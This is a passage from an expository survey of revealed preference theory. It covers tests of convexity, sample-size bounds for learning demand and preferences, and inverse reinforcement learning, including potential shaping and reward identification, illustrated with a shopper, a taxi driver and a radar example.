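Purchases can refute convexity when budgets have a different shape. Suppose a shop charges both coins and ration coupons. A kilogram of meat costs 2 coins and 1 coupon, and a kilogram of vegetables costs 1 coin and 2 coupons. In the first month, a shopper has 9 coins and 8 coupons, and she buys 4 kg of meat and 1 kg of vegetables. In the second month, she has 8 coins and 9 coupons, and she buys 1 kg of meat and 4 kg of vegetables.

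In the first month she could not have bought the second basket, which takes 9 coupons, and in the second month she could not have bought the first, which takes 9 coins. Her choices therefore contain no cycle, and some continuous, monotone preference explains them. But the basket halfway between her purchases, (2.5, 2.5), takes only 7.5 coins and 7.5 coupons. She could have bought it in either month with some of both left over, so she strictly prefers each of her purchases to it. If her preference were convex, the halfway basket would be at least as good as one of her purchases.

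Quah and Tang turn this reasoning into a general test. If the shopper's preference is convex, every mixture of the baskets on any finite menu must be at least as good as the worst basket on that menu. So must any basket she is known to like at least as much as one of those mixtures, and any mixture of the baskets found so far. Repeating these two steps finds every basket that the observer can show to be at least as good as the worst on the menu.

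It must be possible for at least one basket on the menu to be the worst. A basket cannot be the worst if she is known to strictly prefer it to something in the set. In the coupon example, both purchases are strictly better than (2.5, 2.5), which is in the set, so neither can be the worst and no convex preference fits. Quah and Tang call this requirement the separating property, and prove that a strictly increasing and convex preference fits the record if and only if every finite menu of purchased baskets satisfies it.

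With 24 different purchases there are over 16 million menus to check, but Quah and Tang's algorithm needs at most 24 rounds. It starts with all the purchased baskets and removes every one that could be the worst. It repeats this with the remaining baskets until none are left or it cannot remove any more. Some convex preference fits the purchases if and only if the algorithm removes every basket.

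Quah and Tang also show why choices from ordinary budgets cannot refute convexity. At fixed prices, the baskets a shopper cannot afford form a convex region, since any mixture of two such baskets is also unaffordable. They prove that if the baskets outside each budget form a convex region, and so do the baskets on or outside its upper boundary, then any record that fits a strictly increasing preference also fits one that is both strictly increasing and convex. The coupon budgets do not meet this condition. In the first month she could afford neither (4.2, 1) nor (1, 4), but she could afford the basket halfway between them.

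Outside this case, continuity can add a further requirement. Quah and Tang give an example in which a shopper chooses (0, 3) from one budget and (6, 0) from another, and her choices reveal that (6, 0) is strictly better. A strictly increasing and convex preference can explain both choices, but not if it is also continuous. If her preference were continuous, she would also prefer some basket near (6, 0) to (0, 3). By convexity, every mixture of that basket with (0, 3) would be at least as good as (0, 3). But some of these mixtures lie inside the budget from which she chose (0, 3), so they must be worse than (0, 3). The example contradicts a 2014 theorem by Cherchye and colleagues, which implied that continuity would add no requirement here either.

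Choices between lotteries can also refute convexity, depending on what else the observer assumes. In another of Quah and Tang's examples, someone chooses each of two lotteries over a third. An even mixture of the two chosen lotteries makes every payoff from 0 to 1 equally likely, while the rejected lottery has the same average payoff and less risk. A convex preference can explain her choices if the observer assumes only that she prefers higher payoffs, but not if the observer also assumes that she dislikes risk. Convexity implies that she prefers the mixture to the rejected lottery, while her dislike of risk implies the opposite.

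An experimenter who offers pairs of baskets could test the consumer who buys only the cheaper good by asking her to choose between (1.9, 0) and (1, 1), and then between (0, 1.9) and (1, 1). If she takes 1.9 kg of a single good both times, no monotone and convex preference fits her choices. Convexity would make their midpoint, (0.95, 0.95), at least as good as one of them, and therefore at least as good as (1, 1), but monotonicity would make it worse than (1, 1). With choices between pairs, the experimenter could also learn her strict preferences by assuming only monotonicity and continuity, without convexity or the Lipschitz condition.

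## How many choices are needed

The chain theorem guarantees that enough purchases will reveal any strict preference, but it doesn't give the number needed, and near ties can take more than a thousand links. A number fixed in advance would have to work for every preference the shopper might have, so it can exist only if the observer assumes a limit on how complicated that preference is.

### Probably approximately correct forecasts

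Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data a prediction needs, has a standard way to pose this problem. Suppose each month's prices and income are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. After n months, the observer chooses a rule that forecasts what the shopper would buy at any prices and income. The rule's error is the average distance between the forecast and the actual basket, over prices and incomes drawn from the same distribution.

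The observer picks a tolerable error ε and a tolerable risk δ of drawing an unlucky sample, such as one in which prices hardly vary. A class of demand functions is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if, for any ε and δ, some sample size keeps the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same sample size must work for every demand function in the class and every distribution of budgets, and it may grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. If ε is 100 grams and δ is 5%, for example, at least 95% of samples of that size would give forecasts off by less than 100 grams on average.

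This guarantee applies to forecasts on average, so the rule may still predict badly at prices that rarely occur, and it may not reveal how the shopper ranks two particular baskets.

### Why monotone and convex preferences are too varied

Beigman and Vohra (2006), in *Learning from revealed preference*, applied this approach to consumer choice. They proved that no fixed sample size is enough to learn the class of all demand functions from monotone, concave utilities.

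Suppose meat and vegetables both cost 1 coin a kilogram, and a shopper has 8.00 coins one month, 8.01 another, 8.02 a third and so on. She always spends everything, either on about 6 kg of meat and 2 kg of vegetables or on the reverse. Each basket is directly revealed preferred to those she bought with less money, and she could never have afforded a basket from a month when she had more, so her choices cannot form a cycle, whichever months she favours meat. By Afriat's theorem, every possible pattern of choices therefore fits some monotone and convex preference. An observer who knows what she bought with 8.00 and 8.02 coins still cannot infer whether she bought mostly meat or mostly vegetables with 8.01.

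Suppose the observer plans to collect n observations, and there are 2n such budgets, all equally likely. She will see at most half of them. The two possible baskets at each unseen budget are about 5.7 kg apart, so any forecast is off by at least 2.8 kg on average across the two possibilities. So for at least one pattern, the expected error over all the budgets is at least 1.4 kg. This holds for every n, because the budgets can be as close together as we like.

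Kübler and colleagues proved that, for any one pattern, a large enough record would produce accurate forecasts. But no single number of observations is large enough for every pattern.

### What a limit on demand buys

The shopper in this example can reverse her purchases when her budget changes by a hundredth of a coin. A Lipschitz bound on demand rules this out by requiring the distance between any two purchases to be at most L times the distance between the prices and incomes at which she made them. (The Lipschitzian preferences of the chain theorem meet a different condition, which limits indifference curves, and that limit need not be known.) If L is 100, she can buy two baskets 5.7 kg apart only at budgets at least 0.057 coins apart. Her purchases could therefore follow an arbitrary pattern at no more than 18 budgets between 8 and 9 coins.

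Beigman and Vohra proved that demand functions with such a bound are learnable. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, extend their proof and find that, for ℓ goods, a sufficient number of observations is on the order of

(1/ε²) · [ln²(1/ε) · (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)].

The power of L/ε comes from the number of budgets that can lie more than ε/L apart in a bounded region with ℓ + 1 dimensions, one for each price and one for income. The factor 1/ε² appears because estimating an average to within ε usually takes a random sample whose size grows in proportion to 1/ε².

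Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error multiplies the bound by 2^(ℓ+3), which is 128 for four goods and about 134 million for 24. If her purchases depend only on prices relative to income, as any utility maximiser's do, the observer can drop one dimension, and the factor for four goods falls to 64. Raising the confidence level increases the bound much less, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

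These figures may be far too pessimistic for a rational shopper, because the proof uses only the limit L and would apply equally to someone with no preference. The formula also omits a constant that depends on the range of prices and incomes, so it shows how the sample must grow but not how many months are needed.

The observer must also know L. With four goods, doubling L multiplies the main term by 32. No finite record can confirm her value of L, and if that value is too low, her sample may be too small without her noticing. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that L and the distribution of prices may be hard to determine in practice, and they present their theorems mainly as results about what finite data can show in principle. They add that, for uniformly distributed prices, Kübler and colleagues relax the assumption that L is known but give no explicit procedure for computing the relevant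 constants.

### What passing a rationality test shows

Gauthier and colleagues use the bound to find out how often a test such as GARP would detect a shopper who does not maximise any utility function. Suppose her demand is more than ε away from that of every rational consumer. If the sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every demand function that satisfies the limit L and fits her purchases is within ε of her own. None of these functions can be rational, so the test rejects her. A rational shopper always passes. With the number of months fixed, the same reasoning gives the smallest departure from rationality that the test will reliably detect.

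Strictly, this argument needs a test that applies the same limit L to rational consumers. Purchases can satisfy GARP even if only a rational demand that changes faster than L allows could explain them, so a test of GARP alone may need more observations than the theorem states.

To see what samples are needed in practice, Gauthier and colleagues simulated 500 consumers choosing among four goods. They first gave each consumer a Cobb-Douglas demand, meaning that she spends a fixed share of her income on each good, and drew the shares at random. They then shifted some spending between the first and second goods, and between the third and fourth, so that the consumers no longer maximised utility. If a utility maximiser receives compensation for price rises, a small rise in the price of tea changes her coffee purchases exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes her tea purchases.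 The shifts broke this symmetry by an amount ε, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25.

For each ε, they found the smallest sample in which a test rejected at least 90% of the time. They ran four tests. One was for utility maximisation in general, and the others were for narrower theories:

- weak separability, under which her ranking of some goods does not depend on how much she has of the rest
- homotheticity, under which she buys proportionally more of everything as her income rises
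- expected utility

They summarised the results by fitting lines to the logarithms of sample size and ε. If these are natural logarithms, the lines imply the following numbers of observations.

| Theory tested | Smallest departure (ε = 0.02) | Largest departure (ε = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 84 | 27 |
| Weak separability | 30 | 13 |
| Expected utility | 19 | 5 |
| Homotheticity | 11 | 11 |

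Two years of monthly purchases would give 24 observations, just short of the 27 needed to detect even the largest of these departures from utility maximisation. Detection would probably be harder with real data, because the simulated prices ranged from 0.01 to 10, far more than prices usually vary. A shopper whose purchases satisfy GARP for 24 months may therefore still depart from utility maximisation in a way that so few observations were unlikely to reveal.

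The differences between the rows also make it risky to compare theories by how often people fail them. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that GARP may appear to succeed partly because its test is weak at detecting small departures, while expected utility may fail so often in experiments because its test detects negligible ones.

In the fitted line for utility maximisation, halving ε raises the required sample by only about 37%, while the bound increases by a factor of 128. The bound must hold for the worst-case purchasing rule that L allows, whereas the simulations cover one kind of departure. The curves looked similar when Gauthier and colleagues divided the departure unevenly between the two pairs of goods and when they added random measurement error to the purchases.

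### How many questions about pairs

The same difficulty arises when Alice offers Bob pairs of options. Chambers and colleagues proved that her estimate converges to his preference even if he makes random mistakes, but the number of questions she needs depends on the variety of preferences she allows for.

They measure this variety by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the largest n for which Alice can find n pairs such that each of the 2ⁿ lists of answers fits some preference in her class. Suppose Bob ranks lotteries over three schools by expected utility and is not indifferent among all three schools. If Alice asks him to compare school 1 with school 2, and school 2 with school 3, all four lists of answers are possible. If she also asks him to compare school 3 with school 1, he cannot choose 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1. Any other three questions also leave at least one impossible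 list, so the VC dimension is 2.

For monotone and convex preferences over baskets of two goods, the VC dimension is infinite, meaning that there is no limit to how many pairs of baskets can leave every list of choices possible. Take any number of baskets in which the quantities of the two goods multiply to 16, such as (2, 8), (4, 4) and (8, 2). None contains at least as much of both goods as another, or as any mixture of the others, so a monotone and convex preference can rank them in any order. If we divide the baskets into pairs and ask an agent to choose one from each, we could therefore get any list of answers.

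If the VC dimension is finite, a third theorem by Chambers and colleagues gives a rate. To bring her estimate within a distance η of Bob's preference with a probability of at least 1 − δ, Alice needs a number of questions on the order of

(1/r(η)²) · ln(1/δ).

Here r(η) is the smallest lead that a true preference can have over a rival at least η away, where the lead is the difference between the shares of answers the two are expected to match. In the earlier example, Bob's own preference matched 60% of his answers and a rival matched 58%, so the lead was 0.02. Halving the lead quadruples the number of questions needed.

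Chambers and colleagues also prove an explicit bound, which is about 356 million questions for a VC dimension of 2, a lead of 0.02 and 95% confidence. But about 700 questions would be enough to tell Bob's preference from that one rival with the same confidence. The bound is so much larger partly because Alice has to rule out every rival at once, and partly because the constants in such general bounds are very loose.

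The same looseness affects their result for expected utility. If Alice draws lotteries uniformly and Bob's error rate stays below some fixed level under one half, their bound on the number of questions grows as (1/η)^(8(d−1)) for d prizes. With three schools as the prizes, halving η multiplies the bound by 65,536. But if a rival's utilities differ slightly from Bob's, the two disagree on a share of pairs roughly proportional to the difference. The lead is then roughly proportional to η, so by the general theorem, halving η only quadruples the number of questions.

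Chambers and colleagues cite work by Basu and Echenique that finds a finite VC dimension for expected utility and two related models. In Choquet expected utility, the weights people give to events need not add up like probabilities. In max-min preferences, for which the finding covers two possible states of the world, people judge an option by the least favourable of several probability estimates. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) adds models of people who discount future consumption. Over T periods, the VC dimension of the most general version is between T − 1 and T + 1, and for more structured versions it grows only with the logarithm of T. However, *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) notes that economists know the VC dimension of very few of their models.

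### Letting the observer choose the prices

The budgets and pairs so far have been random. A shop that sets its own prices could instead choose each budget based on earlier purchases.

Suppose a shopper always values a kilogram of meat as much as r kilograms of vegetables. She spends everything on meat when it costs less than r times as much as vegetables, and everything on vegetables when it costs more. Each purchase therefore shows whether r is above or below the ratio of the meat price to the vegetable price. If the price ratios are random, most later purchases only confirm what the observer already knows, and after 20 purchases the possible range for r is typically still about a tenth of its original width. If the observer instead sets each ratio at the middle of the remaining range, each purchase halves that range, and 20 purchases narrow it to about a millionth of its original width.

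Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, work out both cases for d goods when utility is a weighted sum of the quantities. With random budgets, the observer needs roughly d/ε purchases, where ε is now the chance of forecasting a basket that is worth less to the shopper than her actual choice, and no method can do much better. With chosen prices, the observer can recover the weights exactly, from a number of purchases proportional to d times the number of binary digits in each weight. If the shopper follows such a utility only most of the time, the observer can still use random purchases to forecast almost as well as the best weighted sum would, but the number of purchases needed then grows roughly as 1/ε².

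A stronger assumption about the form of utility can matter more than the choice of prices. Balcan and colleagues show that two purchases are enough for utilities with a constant elasticity of substitution, which for two goods have the form

(a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If the shopper buys some of both goods, her purchases satisfy a₂/a₁ = (p₂/p₁)(x₂/x₁)^(1−ρ). The shopper who maximises x₁x₂ bought A = (4, 4) when both goods cost 1/8, so a₂/a₁ = 1. She bought B = (6, 1.8) when meat cost 1/12 and vegetables 1/3.6. The ratio a₂/a₁ is the same for both purchases, so 3.33 × 0.3^(1−ρ) = 1, which gives ρ = 0. With equal weights, this utility ranks baskets exactly as x₁x₂ does in the limit as ρ approaches 0.

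Under this assumption, A and B are enough to show that she prefers A to D = (10, 1.2). When the observer assumed only monotonicity and convexity, three purchases left that open. The observer did not have to set the prices, since almost any two months with different price ratios would have worked. But two purchases cannot test the formula. The third, C = (9, 0.8), could have refuted it, but it matches the forecast.

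If the observer assumes only a known L, choosing the prices helps less. The observer can pick a grid of budgets so that every possible budget is within ε/L of a grid point, and forecast that the shopper will buy what she bought at the nearest one. Every forecast is then within ε, with no risk of an unlucky sample. For four goods the grid grows as (L/ε)⁵, so halving the error multiplies the number of purchases by 32 instead of 128. Without a limit on how fast demand changes, even chosen prices cannot guarantee accurate forecasts, because the shopper with 8.00 or 8.02 coins may reverse her purchases at any budget the observer skips.

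## Inferring a reward function from sequential behaviour

An agent such as a driver or a robot changes its later options by acting, whereas the shopper's purchases in one month did not affect what she could buy in the next. An action that looks bad now may lead to something better, so an observer has to separate the action's immediate reward from the value of what follows. If the agent always acts in the same environment, even a complete record of how it behaves in every situation is not enough to do this.

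### States, actions and rewards

Economists and computer scientists both describe the problem with a model called a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state s′, which depends only on s and a. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. A policy gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards.

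Suppose a taxi driver works in two districts, s₁ and s₂. Each hour she either stays in her current district or moves to the other. Staying in s₁ gives her a reward of 1, staying in s₂ gives her 2, and moving gives her 0. Her discount factor is 0.9. The rewards measure how much she likes each hour, so an observer who tracks her car cannot see them.

If she stays in s₂ forever, she collects 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Staying in s₁ forever is worth 10. If she starts in s₁ and moves, she gets nothing for an hour and is then in a district worth 20, so moving is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Her best policy is to move to s₂ and stay there.

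To check that a policy is optimal, it is enough to consider changing one action at a time. Write

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

for the value of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards, where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. In s₁, staying for one more hour before moving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is less than 18. In s₂, moving away is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which is less than 20. No single change helps, so the policy is optimal.

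### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed this calculation. They assumed that an observer knows the transition rule, the discount factor and the agent's optimal policy, and asked which reward functions would make that policy optimal. Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents for tasks such as driving, where people can demonstrate the task more easily than they can write down a reward for it.

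Ng and Russell's best-known condition covers rewards that depend only on the state. List these rewards in a vector R. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes the action its policy recommends in each state, and Pₐ the table for some other action a. The values then satisfy V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Since the reward for the present state is the same whatever the agent does, the recommended action is optimal if it leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition in this way. It is

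(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Suppose for now that the taxi driver gets a reward of R₁ for an hour begun in s₁ and R₂ for an hour begun in s₂, whether or not she moves. The recommended action takes her to s₂, and the alternative takes her to s₁. Under her policy s₂ is worth 10R₂ and s₁ is worth R₁ + 9R₂, so the inequality reduces to R₂ ≥ R₁. Her behaviour shows only that she likes s₂ at least as much as s₁.

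If R is zero in every state, the left-hand side is zero and the inequality holds for any policy and transition rule. Every policy is optimal for an agent that gets no reward from anything, just as every choice is optimal for a consumer who is indifferent between all options. The observer again has to exclude this case by assumption. Even then, the driver's behaviour does not determine a single reward function, because R₁ = 0 and R₂ = 0.1 fit it as well as R₁ = −1 and R₂ = 1 do.

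Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this method gives the driver −1 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. But she would have behaved the same way if she had only slightly preferred s₂, so the size of the difference comes from the method. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir found that the maximum-margin rule amounts to a prior belief that most rewards are at or near zero.

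### An agent whose choices are slightly noisy

Real drivers do not take the same action every time they are in the same place. Most recent work therefore assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often, according to the softmax formula

π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and the sum runs over all the actions b available there. The value of a state is now V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, b), and Q(s, a) is still r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

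Two different models of the agent lead to this formula. In econometrics, the agent always takes the best action, but its payoffs include random shocks that the observer cannot see. These shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. In machine learning, the agent randomises on purpose because it receives a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if the shocks and the bonus have matching scales, the two agents have the same policy for any given reward. An observer therefore cannot tell from any record of states and actions which model is correct.

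With the rewards above, a softmax taxi driver in s₁ moves 58.7% of the time and stays 41.3%. In s₂ she stays 96.6% of the time and moves 3.4%. Her choices vary more in s₁ because her two options there are closer in value.

Under the softmax assumption, the reward cannot be zero everywhere, because she would then choose each action half the time in both districts, and she does not. An observer can also infer from her percentages how strongly she prefers one action to another, since the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their Q values. A driver who never erred would reveal only which action was better. The inference about strength depends on the exact form of the formula, so an observer who is wrong about how the agent errs will also be wrong about how strong its preferences are.

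Behaviour doesn't determine the unit in which rewards are measured, because doubling both the rewards and the scale of the noise doesn't change how often the agent makes each choice. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore follows the usual practice of setting the noise scale to 1.

### Rewards that produce identical behaviour

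Suppose the observer knows the softmax policy exactly, in every state, as well as the transition rule and the discount factor. A theorem describes all the rewards that could have produced it. Two bounded rewards r and r′ give the same policy if and only if there is a bounded function φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state and satisfies

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[φ(s′)] − φ(s).

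This change to the reward, called potential shaping, adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current state. Kang credits the theorem to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for econometric models in 2002, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who stated it for agents with an entropy bonus in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Van der Laan and colleagues restate it as an if-and-only-if result.

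It is easy to check that shaping leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose that shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential, so that the new value is V(s) − φ(s). The new value of an action is then

r(s, a) + γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − φ(s).

The two terms in γE[φ(s′)] cancel, so the Q value of every action in state s falls by φ(s). Putting these new Q values into the formula for the value of a state gives V(s) − φ(s), as supposed. Kang shows that only one set of values can satisfy the equations, so these are the correct values. Subtracting the same number from every action's value does not change the softmax probabilities.

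For the other direction, take logarithms of the softmax formula. This gives log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and therefore

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

If another reward r′ produces the same policy and has values V′, the same equation holds with r′ and V′. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the policy and leaves potential shaping, with φ = V − V′, as the only difference between r and r′. Every reward that produces this policy is therefore a shaped version of r.

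The last equation also shows how to construct every reward that fits the policy. Cao and colleagues point out that the observer can pick any value function and then calculate the one reward that matches both it and the policy.

In the taxi driver example, a potential of 0 at s₁ and 10 at s₂ leaves the reward for staying in s₁ at 1 and changes the reward for staying in s₂ to 2 + 9 − 10 = 1. The reward for moving to s₂ becomes 0 + 9 − 0 = 9, and the reward for moving back becomes 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. A driver with these rewards finds the two districts equally pleasant but enjoys the trip to s₂ and hates the trip back.

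If she makes no errors, her best policy is the same as before. Staying in s₂ forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and moving there from s₁ is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. The table gives each action's reward and its Q value if she acts optimally afterwards.

| Action | Original reward | Original Q value | Shaped reward | Shaped Q value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in s₁ | 1 | 17.2 | 1 | 17.2 |
| Move to s₂ | 0 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
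| Stay in s₂ | 2 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Move back to s₁ | 0 | 16.2 | −10 | 6.2 |

Under both rewards, moving beats staying by 0.8 in s₁, and staying beats moving by 3.8 in s₂. The softmax driver also behaves the same way under both rewards, moving 58.7% of the time in s₁ and staying 96.6% of the time in s₂.

A larger potential can reverse the apparent ranking of the districts. If the potential is 0 at s₁ and 20 at s₂, the reward for staying an hour is 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂. The observer can choose any two numbers as the rewards for staying, and some pair of potentials will produce them. The rewards for moving then adjust to keep the behaviour the same.

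The driver has four rewards, one for each action in each district, but her policy contains only two independent numbers, because the probabilities in each district add up to 1. The two missing numbers are the potentials, one for each district. With 100 states and five actions in each, there would be 500 rewards, 400 independent probabilities and 100 potentials.

If the agent never makes errors, even more rewards are consistent with its policy, and Cao and colleagues note that shaping no longer covers all of them. For example, the driver's best policy would not change if the reward for staying in s₂ were 3 instead of 2, but no potential turns the original reward into this one. A softmax driver would reveal the difference by leaving s₂ less often.

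### Looking ahead, or not

One reward that fits is the logarithm of the policy, which comes from setting all the values to zero. For the driver, this reward is −0.88 for staying in s₁, −0.53 for moving to s₂, −0.03 for staying in s₂ and −3.39 for moving back to s₁. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits the behaviour perfectly, and anyone who knows the policy can write it down without solving for anything.

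A driver with these rewards can choose by looking only at the next hour's reward, because all states have the same value to her. She would behave the same way if her discount factor were zero. The original driver moves to s₂ because of the hours she will spend there, while this one moves because she prefers the trip itself to an hour of staying. An observer who does not know the discount factor therefore cannot tell from the policy whether the driver cares about the future at all. Researchers usually assume a discount factor, though Rawat and Rust cite work by Abbring and Daljord that recovers it under certain restrictions on rewards.

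### What the policy does reveal

All these rewards give the driver the same ranking of complete plans that start in the same place. From s₁, moving to s₂ and staying there is worth 18, and staying in s₁ forever is worth 10, under both the original and the shaped reward. From s₂, staying there is worth 20 and returning to s₁ for good is worth 9 under the original reward. Under the shaped reward they are worth 10 and −1, so the difference is still 11.

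Shaping cannot change these differences because the potentials cancel. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, and the next step subtracts it. Only the starting state's potential remains, so every plan from that state loses the same amount.

Van der Laan and colleagues use this fact to evaluate policies without knowing the true reward. They prove that using the logarithm of the agent's policy as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition rule and discount factor stay the same. For the taxi driver, moving to s₂ for good is then worth −0.53 − 0.9 × 0.34 = −0.84, and staying in s₁ is worth −8.84. The difference is again 8, although the observer has used only her percentages.

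The observer can also predict some choices that the driver has never faced. If the authorities close the road from s₂ back to s₁, staying is the only action left in s₂. The original reward and the logarithm of her policy both imply that she would then move out of s₁ 57.5% of the time, slightly less often than before. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the policy gives the correct prediction whenever someone removes actions without changing the consequences of the rest.

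The two rewards rank the starting points differently, however. Starting in s₂ is better than starting in s₁ under the original reward (20 against 18) but worse under the shaped reward (10 against 18). The driver's choices cannot show which ranking is hers, because she never chooses where she starts. She can choose to go from s₁ to s₂, but that choice includes the trip, and the observer cannot tell how much she likes the trip. An observer who wants to know where she would be better off, or how pleasant an hour in each district is, therefore needs information beyond her policy.

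### Why more observations of the same kind do not help

With a finite record, the observer has to estimate the policy. After 100 visits to s₁, the estimate of how often the driver moves has a standard error of about five percentage points, which falls to about half a point after 10,000 visits. But no number of further visits can rule out the shaped reward, because it was calculated from the exact percentages.

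Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance and travel time. They prove that if some choice of weights reproduces the agent's behaviour, the gap between the learned behaviour and the agent's own, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier results for this kind of method guaranteed only 1/√n. They prove the same 1/n rate for the squared error in the weights, but only by assuming that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. That assumption fails if the features can express potential shaping, and the data then determine the weights only up to changes that don't affect behaviour.

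A consumer who always faces the same prices presents a similar difficulty. If meat and vegetables both cost 1/8 every month, a shopper who maximises x₁x₂ buys (4, 4) every month. A shopper who values a basket by the smaller of the two quantities would do the same. Even 24,000 months of these purchases would not let an observer tell the two preferences apart. The chain theorem avoids this problem because it requires varied prices.

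The environment constrains the agent much as prices and income constrain the shopper, because it determines which futures the agent can reach with each action. The comparison is not exact, since the driver faces different choices in s₁ and s₂. But the same transition rule connects all of these choices, and the potentials cancel in each. To remove the ambiguity, the observer can watch the agent under different transition rules or use information from other sources.

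Mas-Colell's two preferences with the same demand also remained indistinguishable after unlimited data. Economists excluded them with the Lipschitz condition, but no such regularity condition would help here, because the shaped reward for the taxi driver is four ordinary numbers that look no less regular than the original four.

### The same problem in econometrics

Economists met this difficulty before computer scientists did. From the 1980s they developed dynamic discrete choice models, which infer preferences from decisions people make over time. Rawat and Rust compare this work with inverse reinforcement learning and find that the two fields independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

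Economists and computer scientists who infer reward functions from behaviour differ mostly in their aims. Economists want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, and calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could raise welfare and revenue while cutting emissions. Computer scientists more often want a machine to act as a person would. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used a model with 360 million parameters to infer route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

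Both fields usually assume that the agent knows the true transition rule, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Without it, the observer would have to infer the agent's beliefs as well as its rewards. A driver might avoid s₁ because she dislikes it, or because she wrongly believes she would get stuck there.

To pick one reward out of all those that fit, economists often assume that they already know what one action pays in each state. With this anchor action, the observer can recover everything else. Suppose the observer of the taxi driver assumes that moving pays nothing, since she carries no passenger. Applying the equation for r(s, a) to moving gives

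V(s₁) = 0.9V(s₂) − log 0.587 and V(s₂) = 0.9V(s₁) − log 0.034.

With unrounded percentages, the solution is V(s₁) = 18.84 and V(s₂) = 20.34. Applying the same equation to staying then gives the correct rewards, 1 in s₁ and 2 in s₂.

Suppose the observer instead assumes that staying has zero reward in either district. The same method then gives a reward of 8 for moving to s₂ and −11 for moving back. These are the differences we found earlier between plans, now attributed entirely to the two trips. This reward function fits the driver's behaviour just as well, so the observer cannot tell from her choices that the assumption was wrong.

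Kang calls the anchor action a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which policies the model can explain. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions. Both are right. An anchor does no harm if the observer only wants to compare plans in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour give the same comparisons. But if the observer wants to know the reward itself, the anchor is a factual claim about the agent that needs evidence from outside the data.

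Sometimes there is support for assuming a particular reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader can stop at any point, and the researchers assumed that stopping gives zero reward and that no further rewards follow. This is more plausible than assuming a reward for some particular chapter, though it still treats the reader's enjoyment of whatever she does instead as zero.

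### Using Afriat's theorem directly

Vikram Krishnamurthy's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* instead uses Afriat's theorem as a method of inverse reinforcement learning. Its main example is a radar that divides its time among several drones it is tracking. The observer controls the drones and wants to know whether the radar is maximising some utility function, and if so, which.

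The observer sets the price of each drone in each period. The price is the precision with which the radar can predict the drone's movements, so the observer can change it by making the drone fly more or less erratically. The radar's purchases are the shares of its time that it gives to each drone, which the drones can measure. The radar's budget is a limit on the sum of each drone's share multiplied by its price.

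Suppose there are two drones and the limit is 1. In the first period, the prices are 2 and 1, and the radar gives the drones 40% and 20% of its time. In the second, the prices are 1 and 2, and the radar gives the drones 20% and 40%. Each choice reaches the limit, but in each period the other choice would have cost only 0.8. The radar's choices therefore violate GARP, and no utility function that increases with the time spent on each drone can explain them. If the choices had satisfied GARP, the observer could have estimated the radar's utility and forecast its response to new prices.

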